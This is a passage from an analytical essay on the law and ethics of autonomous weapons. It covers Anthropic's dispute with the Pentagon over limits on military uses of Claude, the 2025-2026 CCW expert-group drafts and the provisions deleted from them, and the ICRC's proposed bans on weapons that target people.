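The technical claim is Anthropic's strongest, because a developer usually knows more than its customers about how its model fails. Even Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the *WARBENCH* tests, sometimes made unlawful recommendations. Those tests used written scenarios, and recognising a man with a rifle through smoke may well be harder. But the claim is about current models. A better model would remove the objection, and Amodei offered to work with the Pentagon on making models more reliable.

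It is already unlawful to use a weapon that nobody can reliably direct at military objectives, so the exception for autonomous weapons may add little to what the law already forbids. If so, the two sides would disagree mainly about who decides whether a model is good enough.

The surveillance exception does go beyond the law, though the law in question is American domestic law rather than the law of armed conflict. Amodei argued that American agencies can lawfully buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. Dorsey and colleagues call the company's limits "quite minimal" because they presumably allow mass surveillance of foreigners and might allow Claude to suggest targets to an officer who gives the final order.

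The Pentagon's legal claim depends on what "lawful" covers. If exclusive positivists are right about "excessive", a supplier who agrees to any lawful use also agrees to whatever weight the customer gives to civilian lives, within very wide limits. Dworkin would say the law already contains an answer, but the Pentagon would still decide first what it was, and few strikes reach a court. Dorsey and colleagues ask what happens when the state and the company read the law differently.

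The democratic argument is serious. If a company could change or withdraw a model in the middle of an operation because its managers disapproved, soldiers' lives would depend on unelected people who might not know what was happening. If the makers of engines, radios and maps had the same power, a government could hardly plan a war.

The argument is weaker against terms the company states in advance. In 2016 the drug company Pfizer acted to stop prisons from using its products in lethal injections, although more than half of American states had the death penalty. Pfizer didn't overrule those states, which could look for other drugs or methods. Anthropic had more leverage than Pfizer while Claude had no substitute on some classified systems, but other suppliers were willing. Google had dropped its pledge not to work on weapons in 2025, and OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for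 all lawful purposes. OpenAI's contract cited Directive 3000.09 and barred its models from directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, so that limit would loosen if the Pentagon relaxed its policy.

Competition is also a problem for Anthropic's moral case, because if another company supplies a less reliable model, the refusal may protect nobody. Anthropic can reply that it is responsible for its own contribution whatever others do, just as a soldier who refuses to shoot a prisoner does right even if the man beside him shoots. That reply is stronger for plainly wrongful acts than for a use whose main fault is a high error rate, because the point of objecting to errors is to reduce them.

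McMahan's view implies that both sides are arguing about the wrong limits. If the invading platoon had used Claude to plan its attack on the trench, with a person approving every shot, neither of Anthropic's exceptions would have applied. Yet McMahan thinks the killings would have been wrong, and a supplier who knew about the invasion would share some responsibility for them. On his account, the justice of the customer's wars matters much more than whether a person approves each shot. But a company is not the impartial court he hopes for, and it might judge its own government's wars badly.

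Raz's test for authority suggests dividing the decision between the Pentagon and the developer. The Pentagon may do better by deferring to the developer about when a model fails, and the developer may do better by deferring to officers about what a mission requires. But neither obviously knows better than the other how much a stranger's life should count.

### The Geneva drafts

States can also set stricter limits by treaty. They have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. It has protocols on particular weapons, including one that bans blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a text. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts led by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch worked on elements for a possible new instrument.

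The 18 December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) repeated the Martens Clause in nearly the same words as the Convention's preamble. It also stated that the law of armed conflict imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not on machines". Its recommended measures included human assessment of legal obligations and "due regard for ethical considerations".

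The drafters put the Martens Clause among their statements of existing law, but listed ethics among the things that states "should" do. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reported that the chair described one of his changes as "detangling legal and ethical obligations". A positivist would welcome this separation, but Shahabuddeen would have found it hard to complete, because he thought the Clause had already made conscience a legal standard.

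The ethics phrase was still in the text when the final session began on 31 August. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to keep it, as part of a paragraph on human control and judgment. But that week several governments asked for large cuts. 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21, compares the adopted report with a draft from June. The chair's own account appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting held the following week. Those accounts and a Red Cross paper from August show what happened to several of the December provisions:

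| Provision in the December draft | In the report adopted on 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| A description of the weapons covered | Kept, with new wording |
| "Human judgement and control" | Changed to "control and human judgment" |
| Human responsibility and accountability | Kept |
| A ban on use where nobody can anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as the law requires | Removed |
| Restraint in making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that can't comply with the law | Removed |
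| A limit on the number of engagements | Removed |
| A restriction to military objects | Removed before the final session |
| No significant change to mission parameters without human intervention | Uncertain |

The last row is uncertain because 한겨레21 lists that provision among the deletions, while Turkey was still referring to a paragraph on mission parameters a few hours before adoption. The June draft also required states to be able to predict, trace and explain how a weapon works, but the adopted text contains none of those terms.

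It is also unclear whether the Martens Clause and the ethics phrase were kept. The chair mentioned neither when he presented the report, but he was summarising it under a few broad headings. Losing the Clause would change little, since the Convention's preamble still contains it, but the preamble does not include the ethics phrase.

Delegations fought over the change from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". In the new order, "human" need not apply to "control", so a state could argue that a machine may exercise control.

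The argument about anticipating effects was about what the law already requires. According to 한겨레21, the United States called the ban redundant because another paragraph already required states to use these weapons lawfully. Israel said the ban went further than the law, which requires attackers to assess expected harm reasonably but doesn't make a weapon's use depend on foreseeing its effects. Austria replied that the ban fully reflected existing obligations and that nobody had questioned it before. Article 51(4) of Protocol I gives Israel some support, because it prohibits weapons whose effects an attacker cannot limit but doesn't mention anticipating them. But an attacker who can't anticipate a weapon's effects has no estimate of civilian harm to compare with the military advantage, so it is hard to see how he could apply the proportionality rule.

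The chair removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer for a different reason. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the 3 September session, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. "Should" could have weakened duties that states already had. He left the matter for future negotiations.

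The new description of lethal autonomous weapon systems covers any combination of weapons and components that is capable of finding, choosing and lethally attacking a target without an operator's intervention. The legal scholar Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the word "capable" makes this very broad. A sensor that might pass data to such a weapon could count as part of it and need its own legal review.

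A United Nations transcript records that, before adoption, the chair also distinguished between a particular formation that soldiers have picked out and a class of targets within which the weapon selects. A weapon that selects its targets within a class still fits the description. The difference is like that between gunners shelling a known trench and a drone searching for men with rifles for a week.

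Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal standards. It added that accepting the word "must" did not mean accepting the rule as customary law, which makes it harder to cite Turkey's support later as evidence of a customary rule.

### New rules or the existing ones

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said the September report fell short of the progress states had made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The Convention's Review Conference was to decide in November. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reported that the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer had proposed thirty days of negotiations over two years, leading to a "draft protocol". Seven countries wanted a draft sooner, in 2027.

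On 21 November the parties agreed to something weaker. The expert group will draft an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and only afterwards will states decide whether it should be binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a significant step forward. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* called it a diluted mandate. Jurist more cautiously describes the 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

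The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already governs autonomous weapons. At the September meeting, Russia had said that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions, that these weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. Almost everyone accepts that existing law applies, but the dispute over anticipating effects suggests that the law isn't precise enough for a weapon to apply without a person present.

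In its August paper, the ICRC proposed two rules that go beyond existing law. The first would ban autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The second would limit all other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars, so they could never be used against a bridge or a bus, even while soldiers were using it.

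The wording of the ban follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning such mines. The ICRC is concerned about the danger to people who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police might acquire autonomous weapons that target people, although human rights law allows officers to use force only as a last resort. The weapons could also spread to armed groups and criminals.

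These arguments are mostly about risk, while the public case is more openly moral. In August the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). On 3 December, less than two weeks after the conference, the ICRC blog post *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) called for states to return to a specific ban on weapons that target people.

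The moral argument doesn't quite fit the proposed rules. An autonomous weapon that recognises a tank may kill the three people inside it, and the ICRC would allow that. If the wrong lies in letting a machine decide who dies, the crew have the same complaint as an infantryman standing beside the tank. The argument from risk better explains why the rules treat them differently, since a tank can't be mistaken for a civilian as easily as a man can, and its crew can't become civilians by putting down a rifle. A defender of the moral argument could answer that the weapon targets a machine and that the crew's deaths are a side effect, but that is hard to believe of a missile designed to destroy crewed tanks.

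### Morality, facts and power

Settling the facts would end only some of these disagreements. If tests showed that an autonomous weapon made fewer mistakes than soldiers, including about people trying to surrender, Anthropic's stated reason for refusing to supply fully autonomous weapons would disappear, and so would the ICRC's main legal worry. The argument that such weapons violate human dignity would remain, and whether it made the weapon illegal would depend on how law relates to morality. Those who think the principles of humanity are already law could call the weapon illegal, while positivists who shared the moral objection would have to ask states for a new rule.

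Settling the moral question would leave other disputes open. Israel and Austria could agree on how much civilians matter and still disagree about whether the law requires attackers to anticipate a weapon's effects. Russia's claim that autonomous weapons would reduce harm is a prediction, and records of their use could eventually support or refute it.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about power. States that expect to lead in autonomous weapons would lose more from a ban than states that expect to face them, and the consensus rule lets the leading states block one. Such interests can still matter after a ban exists. The United States and Russia never joined the mine treaty, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left it in late 2025 and early 2026. Those five governments cited the threat from Russia, which they could do without changing their minds about what mines do to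 civilians.
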